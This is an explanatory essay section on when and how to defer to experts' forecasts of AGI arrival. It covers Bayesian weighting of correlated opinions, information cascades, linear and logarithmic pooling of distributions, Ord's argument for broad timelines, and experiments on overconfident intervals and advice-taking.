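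Outsiders can detect conflicts of interest much more easily than a bias shared by a whole field. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Forecasts from staff at AI companies also deserve some caution, because their employers may benefit if investors expect AGI soon.

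Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence of who is an expert. A novice in 2001 can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. If someone repeatedly makes predictions that novices can later check, novices can recognise that person's expertise without sharing it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked repeatedly in this way, so novices can only check forecasts on related questions, such as next year's test scores or chip production, and hope that skill at these carries over.

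Counting how many experts agree can mislead, because some of them may simply be repeating others. Goldman shows this with Bayes's rule. Suppose X believes a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Starting from 50%, learning that X believes it multiplies the odds by four and takes the novice to 80%. Learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds again, by

P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false).

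If Y is as reliable as X and formed an opinion independently, this ratio is also four, and the novice reaches 94%. If Y repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are 100%, so the ratio is one and the novice stays at 80%, even with a thousand such followers. If Y checks X's reasoning and agrees 90% of the time when X is right but only 45% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is two and the novice reaches 89%.

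Goldman adds that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other. A novice therefore can't assume that their opinions are independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that opinions which aren't independent can still add evidence. They could do so, for example, if people are good at choosing whom to follow. The size of someone's following would then be some evidence of reliability, although it would be better evidence about the leader than about the leader's opinion on any one question.

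### Whether anyone is an expert on dates

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows a substantial number of truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. Knowing slightly more than everyone else isn't enough. He also distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers want to answer, from secondary questions about what the existing evidence and arguments are.

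*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) discusses the argument that widespread disagreement between peers leaves a field with no experts. One possible reply is that the disagreement threatens only the peers' knowledge of the primary questions, so they can still be experts on the secondary ones. Another is that being reliable about the primary questions may be enough for expertise, even without knowledge of them.

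Forecasts of AGI fit this description well. The primary question is when it will arrive, and people who have studied that for years give medians twenty years apart under similar definitions. Many of them are experts on the evidence, such as chips, test results and research methods, but that doesn't show they can use it to predict the date. Deferring to them on the date requires a reason to think their estimates are better than other people's. Todd found that AI experts underestimated recent progress by less than superforecasters did, which is a limited reason to think so.

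Lewis thinks that when even the best-informed people can't settle a question, an outsider has little hope of doing better, so he doesn't take a field's lack of experts as a reason for people to trust themselves. In such a field, a forecaster in deep ignorance can't get a distribution by deferring either, so she still has to defend a prior.

It can also be unclear which experts to ask. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have expected one. In another of Lewis's cases, astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration space travel would need. But the astronomers weren't experts on whether anyone could produce it, so their view that space travel was infeasible deserved less weight.

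Lewis therefore suggests that people might work out for themselves how the parts of a question fit together, and defer to specialists on each part. For AGI, a forecaster could ask chip analysts about future computing power and AI researchers about how performance improves with it. This uses expertise where it exists, but the overall forecast then depends heavily on the forecaster's own judgement about how to divide up the problem.

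### When institutions are predictably wrong

Yudkowsky's *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017) argues that we can often predict where experts will fail by looking at their incentives. His example of a trustworthy source is the stock market for large companies. Thousands of skilled people compete to find mistakes in the prices, quickly learn whether they were right, and earn fortunes if they were, so an amateur who thinks a price is obviously wrong should doubt herself first.

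Yudkowsky believed, from reading economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. A friend asked how someone with no training in economics could know this. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could profit by correcting the mistake. Traders who had noticed it had already allowed for it in share prices, only the Bank could change its policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. A serious error could therefore last for years even though many people knew about it.

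The Bank soon changed its policy under a new governor, and Yudkowsky reports that output, which had been falling, grew by 2.3%. This is weak evidence, since we can't tell from a single period of growth what caused it, and he admits that he chose a favourable example. He also found later that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, so he was arguably choosing between groups of experts, which a modest person also has to do.

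John's record is also a reason for modesty. Yudkowsky says John had caught him making other mistakes, and had won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky's test implies that published AGI dates deserve far less trust than share prices, because forecasters wait years to learn whether they were right and many have little to lose by being wrong. But this shows only that the consensus could easily be mistaken. Lewis answers all such arguments by asking "How are you better?" An expert with a poor record is still no worse than a critic with no record, and may know more. A bias that affects professionals may also affect amateurs. If one group of experts is discredited, another may still know more than the critic.

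Yudkowsky warns of this danger in *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the same book. He says a careless thinker will blame every opinion she dislikes on a broken institution, even physicists' views on the Higgs boson.

The dispute is partly about how often people who defy the experts turn out to be right. Critics of deferring point to mavericks whom experts once ridiculed, and to the time new evidence takes to persuade everyone else. Lewis answers that mavericks have more often been wrong. He compares the best-known contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. If so, a good contrarian's dissent should make us less confident in the consensus without persuading us that the contrarian is right. But Lewis relies on his impression of these people rather than a count of their successes and failures, and Yudkowsky likewise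 relies on a few examples.

There are also many positions between these two. *Against Modesty's Bailey*, for example, accepts a weak form of modesty but rejects the strong form. It adds that calling someone a peer means giving their opinion as much weight as your own, not mostly deferring to them.

### What a group loses when everyone defers

Deferring can make a group less accurate even if it makes each person more accurate. Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive early or late, and each person in a group has one private piece of evidence that is correct two times in three. They take turns announcing which they think is more likely, after hearing everyone before them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own.

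If the first two people both say "early", the third should say so too, because their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one. Her announcement therefore reveals nothing about her own evidence, and everyone after her is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

Each successive pair of people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise, their announcements cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 1/9 divided by 5/9, or 20%, however many people join. On average, only 3.6 people reveal their evidence before the cascade begins. If 101 people instead reported their own evidence without listening to each other, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

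Each person in this example gave the answer most likely to be right, given what she had heard, but in doing so she hid evidence that others could have used.

Announcing probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would tell readers more, but only if they know what went into each figure. In Lewis's three-person example, Charlie doesn't know this and counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. The error can be much larger in a longer chain.

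Suppose ten people publish probabilities in turn, and each treats every earlier figure as independent evidence. The first has evidence for an early arrival and says 67%. The other nine each have equally strong evidence for a late one. The second person combines the 67% with her own evidence and says 50%. The third combines the 67% and the 50% with her own evidence and also says 50%, as does everyone after her. Combined correctly, the ten pieces of evidence give an early arrival a 1 in 257 chance, or 0.4%. But no one goes below 50%, because each new person counts the first person's evidence in full and treats every published 50% as favoring neither side, so the evidence behind those later figures is lost.

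If all ten had published their independent impressions, a reader would have seen one figure of 67% and nine of 33%, and could have worked out the right answer. This is the main reason Lewis advises publishing impressions but acting on all-things-considered beliefs. Impressions are more useful to other people, who can combine them with their own, while all-things-considered beliefs are more likely to be right.

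A group also needs people to do original work, because if everyone only averaged other people's opinions, no one would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks economists should develop their own models without deferring to the consensus, but should carry out the consensus policy if put in charge. Lewis doubts that everyone can manage this, since people may find it hard to spend years on an idea they expect to fail. He suggests that overconfident specialists could look for new ideas while more cautious people judge how much weight the results deserve.

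He doesn't think effective altruists and the related rationalist movement, the communities where he sees most of this debate, have achieved such a division of labour. In his view, they praise independent thinking but defer heavily to a few "thought leaders". If he is right, ten similar AGI timelines from those communities may represent fewer than ten independent estimates.

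## Combining several sources, and what that does to the spread

A forecaster who treats another person's timeline as evidence still has to decide how far to move towards it and how wide her own forecast should be afterwards. If each person gives a single estimate, how far she should move depends on how large each person's errors usually are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

### How much weight to keep

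Suppose she and an expert each estimate how many years a technology will take, and neither tends to be too early or too late. Her errors have standard deviation s₁ and the expert's have standard deviation s₂. The correlation r between their errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. If she gives her own estimate weight w and the expert's weight 1 − w, the variance of the result (its standard deviation squared) is

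w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r s₁s₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this smallest:

w = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂).

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) credits this result to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Physicists combine measurements the same way, using a method that *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) traces to the 1930s.

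The table shows the results when her standard deviation is 10 years and the expert's is 5.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on her own estimate | Standard deviation of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | −33% | 4.5 years |

If the errors are unrelated, her estimate still gets 20% of the weight, even though its variance is four times the expert's. At a correlation of 0.5 it gets none. In general, she should defer completely when

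r = s₂/s₁.

A person's estimate adds nothing to an expert's when her error is the expert's error plus some unrelated noise, for example because she got her view from a careless reading of the expert's work. Elga's weather forecaster, who has all of Elga's evidence and more, is a similar case.

Above that correlation, the best weight on her estimate is negative. If r is 0.8, she says 30 years and the expert says 20, the formula gives 16.7 years. This is earlier than either estimate because probably both have erred in the same direction and she has erred further. But Radchenko and colleagues warn that negative weights are unstable, because a small error in r can change them a lot. Most researchers set them to zero.

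Lewis's comparison of a sundial with an atomic clock also fits the formula. If her errors are ten times as large as the expert's and unrelated to them, her own view should get only 1% of the weight. When the expert is much better, splitting the difference can be less accurate than copying the expert. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 5 years and unrelated errors, an equal average has a standard deviation of 5.6 years, compared with 5 for the expert alone.

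Equal weights are still hard to beat when nobody knows the true error sizes. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues try to explain why combinations that use estimated optimal weights often perform poorly in practice. Economists can at least estimate the weights from long records of forecasts and outcomes, but no such record exists for AGI dates.

Dates cause another problem because people who expect a shorter wait usually state a smaller error in years. Suppose one forecaster says 10 years, give or take 5, and another says 40, give or take 20. If their errors are unrelated, the formula gives the early forecaster 94% of the weight and a combined estimate of 11.8 years, even though both state an error of 50%. Equal weights would give 25 years, or 20 if we average the logarithms. Lista describes the same bias in physics, where measurements that happen to be low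 can get too much weight because their stated uncertainties are also low.

### Four ways to combine distributions

Forecasters who publish whole distributions give more information, but their distributions can be combined in several ways. Suppose two forecasters each have a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years, one centred 10 years from now and the other 30. All four methods in the table give an average wait of 20 years.

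| Method | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of arrival in years 15 to 25 | Why the forecasters are assumed to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11.2 years | 6 to 34 years | 16% | One of them is right, and we can't tell which |
| Logarithmic pool | 5 years | 14 to 26 years | 68% | Each has good reasons for ruling out some dates |
| Averaging quantiles | 5 years | 14 to 26 years | 68% | Each has a noisy copy of the same sound forecast |
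| Multiplying independent evidence | 3.5 years | 15 to 25 years | 84% | Each has seen separate evidence about the date |

The linear pool averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each date. Here it has two peaks, at 10 and 30 years, and a low point at 20. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this method when someone knows nothing about a subject and can't tell which of two experts to trust. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and the other 1%, the linear pool gives 5.5%.

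The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' densities, then rescales it so that the total probability is 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives 3.2% for the two experts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method gives substantial weight to an expert's low probability for an outcome. If one forecaster gives a date zero probability, so does the pool, whatever probability the other gives.

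Averaging quantiles means averaging dates instead of probabilities. The two medians, 10 and 30 years, average to 20, and the two 90th percentiles, 16.4 and 36.4 years, average to 26.4.

Averaging quantiles and the logarithmic pool agree in the table only because the two forecasters are equally confident. If the early forecaster had a standard deviation of 2 years and the late one had 8, averaging quantiles would still give a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 5. The logarithmic pool would give a forecast close to the more confident forecaster's, with a mean of 11.2 years and a standard deviation of 2.7.

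Multiplying is the right method when each forecaster has separate evidence, but it also requires knowing what they believed before they saw it. Suppose two people both started at 1%, and each then found independent evidence that raised their probability to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so together they raise the probability to 55%. Any kind of averaging would leave it at 10%. (The 3.5 years in the table assumes that both forecasters started with an even spread over years.)

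*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* considers this Bayesian approach the ideal but notes that people use it less than pools, because it is hard to work out how likely each forecast would be if a given answer were true.

The example in the table also casts doubt on the assumption of independent evidence. If both forecasters' errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 5 years, their forecasts would be 20 or more years apart only about once in 200 cases. Such a gap is a reason to suspect that at least one forecaster is overconfident or biased before multiplying their distributions to get an even narrower one.

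The methods also respond differently to years of failure. Suppose 15 years pass without the technology. The early forecaster gave this a 16% chance and the late one gave it almost 100%. Someone who made a linear pool at the start and updated it by Bayes's rule would now put 86% of the weight on the late forecaster. But if she asked both for new distributions and averaged them equally, each would still get half the weight. A logarithmic pool gives the same result whether she pools before or after updating.

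### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

The variance of a linear pool has two parts. One is the average of the forecasters' own variances, which reflects each person's doubt. The other is the variance of their averages, which reflects their disagreement. With two equally weighted forecasters whose distributions have averages m₁ and m₂, this gives

variance of the pool = (s₁² + s₂²)/2 + (m₁ − m₂)²/4.

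In the example, the pool's variance is 25 + 100 = 125, so its standard deviation is 11.2 years. Disagreement between the forecasters accounts for 80% of the variance. If their forecasts were centred 18 and 22 years out instead, disagreement would account for only 14%, and the standard deviation would be 5.4 years.

Averaging quantiles drops the disagreement entirely. The result would have a standard deviation of 5 years even if the forecasters were a century apart. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (2023), Howerton, Runge and colleagues studied the choice between these two methods for epidemic models, where people often have to make decisions before anyone can check the predictions. They recommend counting the disagreement as uncertainty if each prediction describes a different possible future, and dropping it if the differences are more like sampling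 error.

Differences between forecasts of AGI dates are hard to dismiss as noise. Someone who expects AGI in four years and someone who expects it in thirty usually disagree about whether current methods are enough. Averaging their dates gives a year that neither considers especially likely, which favours the linear pool.

### Why a pool of good forecasts is too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if calibrated forecasters sometimes give different forecasts, any linear pool of those forecasts is too wide.

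The proof uses the percentile at which each outcome falls in each forecaster's distribution. A calibrated forecaster's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across events. The outcome's percentile in an equally weighted pool is the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. Unless the forecasters' percentiles are always identical, averaging moves them towards the middle, so outcomes fall near the centre of the pool too often.

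For example, suppose a technology needs new hardware and then new software, and the times these take are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. One forecaster knows exactly how long the hardware will take, and another knows this for the software. If they shared this information, they could work out the exact date. Combining their forecasts instead gives a spread that is too wide, even though each forecast is calibrated. The 80% interval of their linear pool contains the true date 96% of the time, and the 80% interval from averaging their quantiles contains it 93% of the time.

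Gneiting and Ranjan agree that combining the underlying information would be best, but quote an earlier paper on why this is rarely possible. The reasons, which all apply to AI, are that there may be too much data, companies may keep it confidential, and experts may be unable to say what their intuitions are based on.

Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to sharpen the pool. One of them, the beta-transformed pool, replaces each cumulative probability u with B(u), where B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution. If both of its parameters are 2,

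B(u) = 3u² − 2u³.

This leaves 50% unchanged but lowers 20% to 10.4% and raises 80% to 89.6%. Applied to the forecasters centred at 10 and 30 years, it narrows the 80% interval from 6–34 years to 9–31 years. Setting both parameters to 1 changes nothing, and setting them equal but below 1 widens the forecast. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports work in which transformed pools were better calibrated and sharper than equally weighted ones. But as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains, the parameters have to be estimated from training data. There are no past AGI dates to estimate them from, so a forecaster can't tell how much to sharpen her forecast, or whether to widen it instead.

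Howerton and colleagues describe a simpler method, called trimming, that doesn't need past outcomes. At each date, the forecaster drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities and averages the rest. If five people give 5%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 90% to arrival by 2035, trimming lowers the average from 39% to 33%. The method suits groups whose combined forecast would otherwise be too wide. For groups whose members are overconfident and close together, Howerton and colleagues suggest dropping the middle values instead. The forecaster therefore still has to judge which kind of group she has.

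The theorem assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated, and most experts aren't. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts gave distributions for quantities in their own fields, including 580 quantities whose true values were known. Only 26% of the experts passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. Quantile averages failed the test in 28 of the 49 studies, while equally weighted linear pools failed in only two. The linear pools were much less informative, but their extra width made up for the experts' overconfidence.

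There is also a case for averaging quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the result always has a lower variance than the linear pool, and argues that its shape can sometimes make it the better forecast even when the linear pool is already overconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two methods. But Cooke's results are a good reason not to narrow the pooled distribution without evidence that the experts are calibrated.

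### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues for broad timelines mainly on the grounds that experts continue to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. His own distribution has a median of 2038, 12 years away, and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. It has a long right tail even on a logarithmic scale, because the upper end of the interval is about eight times the median wait, while the median wait is four times the lower end.

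To illustrate the disagreement, Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. By contrast, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that someone with a narrow range must think her peers rarely see the question more clearly than she does, when on average they do half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

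Ord adds that many experts have broad distributions themselves. In 2023, Erdil, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable for a reader to use a mixture of the three, which is a linear pool.

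In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives further reasons that make a late date for AGI more plausible and don't depend on disagreement. He points out that AI keeps mastering tests that once seemed to be the last obstacle, and nobody knows how many more obstacles there are. He also expects the growth in computing power to slow, and thinks new conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary.

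### Whether disagreement justifies breadth

Ord assumes more than he needs to when he appeals to peers, because a forecaster can reject Elga's equal weight view and still have a broad distribution. Suppose her own forecast is centred on 10 years and someone else's on 30, both with a standard deviation of 5. If she gives the other forecast only 15% of the weight in a linear pool, her 90th percentile moves from 16 to 28 years. At 5%, it moves only to 18. To keep a narrow 80% interval, she has to be about 90% sure that the people who expect a much later date are wrong.

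But a forecast doesn't always need to be wide when experts disagree. Lewis's point about averaging independent errors applies here too. If the medians of 100 experts on AGI had independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 years and no shared bias, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of only 1 year. A linear pool of their forecasts would still have a standard deviation of at least 10 years.

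For Ord's argument to work, the experts must therefore share errors that averaging can't remove. Lista gives the formula for combining two measurements that share an error. If u₁ and u₂ are the standard deviations of their separate errors and c is that of the shared one, the best combination has variance

1/(1/u₁² + 1/u₂²) + c².

Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, one independent with a standard deviation of 5 years and one shared by all forecasters with a standard deviation of 8 years. The error of the average of two forecasts then has a standard deviation of 8.7 years, and averaging 100 forecasts lowers it only to 8.0.

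AGI forecasters probably share errors, because they read the same papers, react to the same new systems and often talk to each other. Ord cites a graph of forecasts on the site Metaculus, where the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in the space of five years. If the recent figure is roughly right, most of the earlier forecasters were wrong in the same direction. The recent forecasters could be the ones who are wrong, but that would also be a shared error.

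Disagreement among forecasters supports a broad distribution, but its size isn't a good guide to how broad the distribution should be. Disagreement reflects only the errors that forecasters don't share. A shared error moves all their dates together, so they can agree closely and still be far from the truth. If AGI forecasters converged on 2032 next year, a linear pool of their forecasts would become much narrower, even if they had only persuaded each other.

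The pool can also be too wide. If the experts have already widened their distributions to allow for each other's views, pooling them counts some of the disagreement twice. Some apparent disagreement also comes from different definitions of AGI, and a pool of forecasts about different events isn't a forecast of any one of them. The three forecasts from 2023 avoid the problem of differing definitions because they answer the same question.

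The width of each expert's own distribution is a stronger reason to spread probability widely, because it doesn't depend on which experts we pool. In a set of leading estimates from 2023 that Ord reproduces from Epoch AI, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Averaging the 10th percentiles and the 90th percentiles of such forecasts gives an interval that is also at least 50 years wide, even though this method ignores disagreement among the experts. Someone who wants a narrower forecast would have to argue that these experts were underconfident, or that the evidence since 2023 has settled much of the question.

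### Deferring and the chance of an early date

Deferring to others can make the median date later and still raise the chance of a very early date, as one reader of Ord's essay found.

Suppose a forecaster has a median of five years and gives arrival within one year a 2% chance. She combines her forecast with two others and gives her own 70% of the weight. She gives 20% to someone who thinks arrival within a year is impossible and puts 90% on a wait of more than five years. She gives the remaining 10% to someone who puts 40% on arrival within a year and 10% on a wait of more than five.

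| | Weight | Arrival within one year | Wait of more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own view | 70% | 2% | 50% |
| Late forecaster | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| Early forecaster | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Linear pool | | 5.4% | 54% |

Her median moves later, but the probability she gives to arrival within a year nearly triples. In a linear pool, even a few people who take an extreme date seriously can greatly increase its probability. A logarithmic pool would give arrival within a year zero probability, because one of the three thinks it is impossible.

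The effect is larger for someone who starts with a late median. If she puts the chance of arrival within two years at 1% and gives 20% weight to a source that puts it at 25%, her probability rises to 5.8%.

### Whether breadth should change plans

Ord thinks a broad distribution should affect what people do. He compares a government to a mayor whose town lies next to a volcano. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more, the mayor should prepare for both. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start on earthworks that would divert the lava if the eruption comes later. Ord believes governments pay too little attention to the chance that transformative AI will come soon.

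Ord worries about the opposite mistake among people who already work on AI risk. Some of them dismiss new research fields, organisations and books because these take years to have an effect and AI may arrive first. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an impact keeps 80% of its expected value. He tells Wiblin in an interview that even a 50% loss would matter little if the slower project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

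The reader who reported the effects of deferring accepted broad timelines but still thought most people should focus on AI arriving early. They argued that fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, that it is easier to plan for a world similar to today's, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous. Work aimed at early dates would also usually remain useful if AI came late, while the reverse is less often true. This reader gave a 50% chance of AI research and development being fully automated within five years, a different milestone from Ord's.

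How much of this dispute is about dates? Let p be the chance that AI arrives within five years. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if AI comes later than that and k if it comes sooner. A slow project is worth V if AI comes later and nothing if it comes sooner. The slow project is better when

V > 1 + kp/(1 − p).

| Value of quick work if AI comes early (k) | Slow project must be worth, if p is 20% | Slow project must be worth, if p is 50% |
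|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 11 |

If early arrival doesn't make quick work more valuable, a slow project worth more than twice as much as a quick one is the better choice whether the probability of early arrival is 20% or 50%. If early arrival makes quick work ten times as valuable, a slow project worth ten times the usual value of a quick one is clearly better at 20% but slightly worse at 50%. Two people with the same broad distribution could therefore choose opposite careers because they disagree about how much early arrival raises the value of quick work (k) or how much the slow project is worth (V).

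Another reader doubted that the field was as well prepared for an early date as Ord supposed. This reader argued that much research on problems other than alignment assumes a long wait and does not address how anyone would solve those problems if the wait were short.

Ord argues that people should specialise. Somebody should prepare for each plausible period, but not everyone needs to prepare for all of them. Someone who can achieve a lot this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first.

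## Experiments on stating ranges and taking advice

Pooling forecasts works well only if people can say how uncertain they are and weigh other people's forecasts sensibly. Psychologists have tested both abilities since the 1960s, mostly with questions whose answers the experimenter can look up.

### Ranges that miss too often

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students to estimate quantities such as annual American egg production. For each quantity, the students gave a range they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* describes one group for which 34% of the true values fell outside these ranges, instead of 2%. The experimenters then showed the students their results, explained calibration and gave them new questions. This time, 19% of the true values fell outside. If the errors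 followed a bell curve, the students' ranges were about 41% as wide as they should have been before the training and 56% as wide after it.

When Alpert and Raiffa asked another group for "astonishingly" low and high values, 38% of the true values still fell outside the ranges.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's ranges contained the true value more often when they were asked for each end separately. Some people gave a single range that they were 80% sure of for questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. Their ranges contained the true value 39% of the time. Others gave one value that they were 90% sure was too low and, in a separate question, another that they were 90% sure was too high. These two values also mark out an 80% range, but it contained the true value 57% of the time. Separate questions may prompt people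 to think about the quantity twice.

Some of the misses come from inconsistent widths. Suppose someone's 80% ranges are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the true value 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of only 71%. Soll and Klayman found that inconsistency did cause some misses, but the main cause was that the ranges were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% of the necessary width.

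People do much better when they judge a range than when they produce one. In two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), participants estimated the chance that a given range contained the answer, and the overconfidence almost disappeared. People may even doubt ranges they have just produced. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain, then estimated that only about half of those ranges would be right.

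One explanation is that people recall a few similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all such cases. If someone remembers four cases and gives the range from the lowest to the highest, a fifth case from the same population has only a 3 in 5 chance of falling inside, even though the range covers every case she remembers. If someone else proposes the range, she can check what share of her remembered cases fall inside it, and a small sample does not bias that share in the same way.

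Haran developed a method that uses this difference. The judge sees the whole range of possible values, already divided into intervals, and gives each interval a probability. The method reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. Ord used the same format when he divided Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms. In both cases, the choice of intervals can affect the answer.

Expertise doesn't remove the bias. In another paper called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university. Each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as novices' ranges did.

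This is a good reason to widen an expert's distribution even when adopting her median date for AGI. It is harder to say how much wider it should be. If an 80% interval runs from 3.3 to 30 years around a median of ten, and it has only 40% of the necessary width on a logarithmic scale, the corrected interval runs from eight months to 156 years. But that correction is based on questions about known facts, and some AGI forecasters have already widened their timelines to allow for overconfidence.

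### How far people move towards advice

Experiments on deference usually follow the judge-advisor design. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then decides whether to revise her own. The weight she gives the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If she dates an event to 1800, the adviser says 1850 and she settles on 1815, the weight is 30%.

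In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger tested how people take advice when estimating the dates of historical events. Their participants gave the advice roughly 30% of the weight on average. Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review found the same tendency to favour one's own estimate, which psychologists call egocentric discounting, in many other studies. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) notes that how much people discount advice depends on their own knowledge and uncertainty, the adviser's apparent expertise and the stakes. One likely cause of the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's number.

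How much accuracy the judge loses depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years and the adviser's errors are unrelated to hers.

| Adviser's standard deviation | Judge alone | 30% weight on advice | Best weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 7.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | 7.2 years | 4.5 years |

A judge who discounts advice still gets most of its benefit when the adviser is as good as she is, but loses about half of it when the adviser is much better. Egocentric discounting therefore hurts people who know little the most, including a forecaster in deep ignorance if a better-informed source exists.

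### Averaging or choosing

An average weight of 30% on advice can mislead. Soll and Larrick, in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), found that in individual revisions people often kept their own estimate, sometimes split the difference and sometimes adopted the adviser's estimate outright. Much of the time they chose one estimate instead of combining the two, though they would usually have been more accurate if they had averaged every time.

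When the truth lies between two estimates, averaging them gives a smaller error, on average, than picking one at random. If one estimate is 10 years too early and the other is 6 years too late, their average is 2 years off. If both are too early, by 10 and 6 years, their average is 8 years off, which is no worse than the average error from picking one at random.

Choosing one judge's estimate can still be more accurate than averaging if one judge is much better and the person revising can tell which. Choosing also does better when the judges' errors are similar, because averaging then cancels less error. The table shows how often someone must pick the better judge for choosing to produce a smaller average error than averaging. It assumes bell-curve errors with no bias.

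| Worse judge's typical error, relative to the better judge's | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Averaging always wins | 82% |
| 2 times | 88% | 68% |
| 3 times | 71% | 60% |

When two judges' errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates works better than always picking the better judge, unless the worse judge's errors are at least 1.7 times as large. AGI forecasters probably share many errors, which makes choosing more attractive than in the left-hand column. But for choosing to work better than averaging, a forecaster would still need to identify the better judge well over half the time, without a track record to go by.

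### The Good Judgment experiments

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, ran the largest experiments with real forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different conditions and asked them to estimate the probabilities of events.

Some forecasters received a short training module that taught them to start from reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that the module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group in each of the four years. A calibrated forecaster who always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and cutting that by 6 to 11% is like learning enough to say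 73 to 75% instead, which is a modest gain but a remarkable one for such short training.

Other volunteers worked in teams, where they shared information and could see and challenge the reasons behind each other's forecasts. This helped guard against the cascades that occur when people hear only each other's conclusions. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. After that year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters, and they stayed ahead of the other groups.

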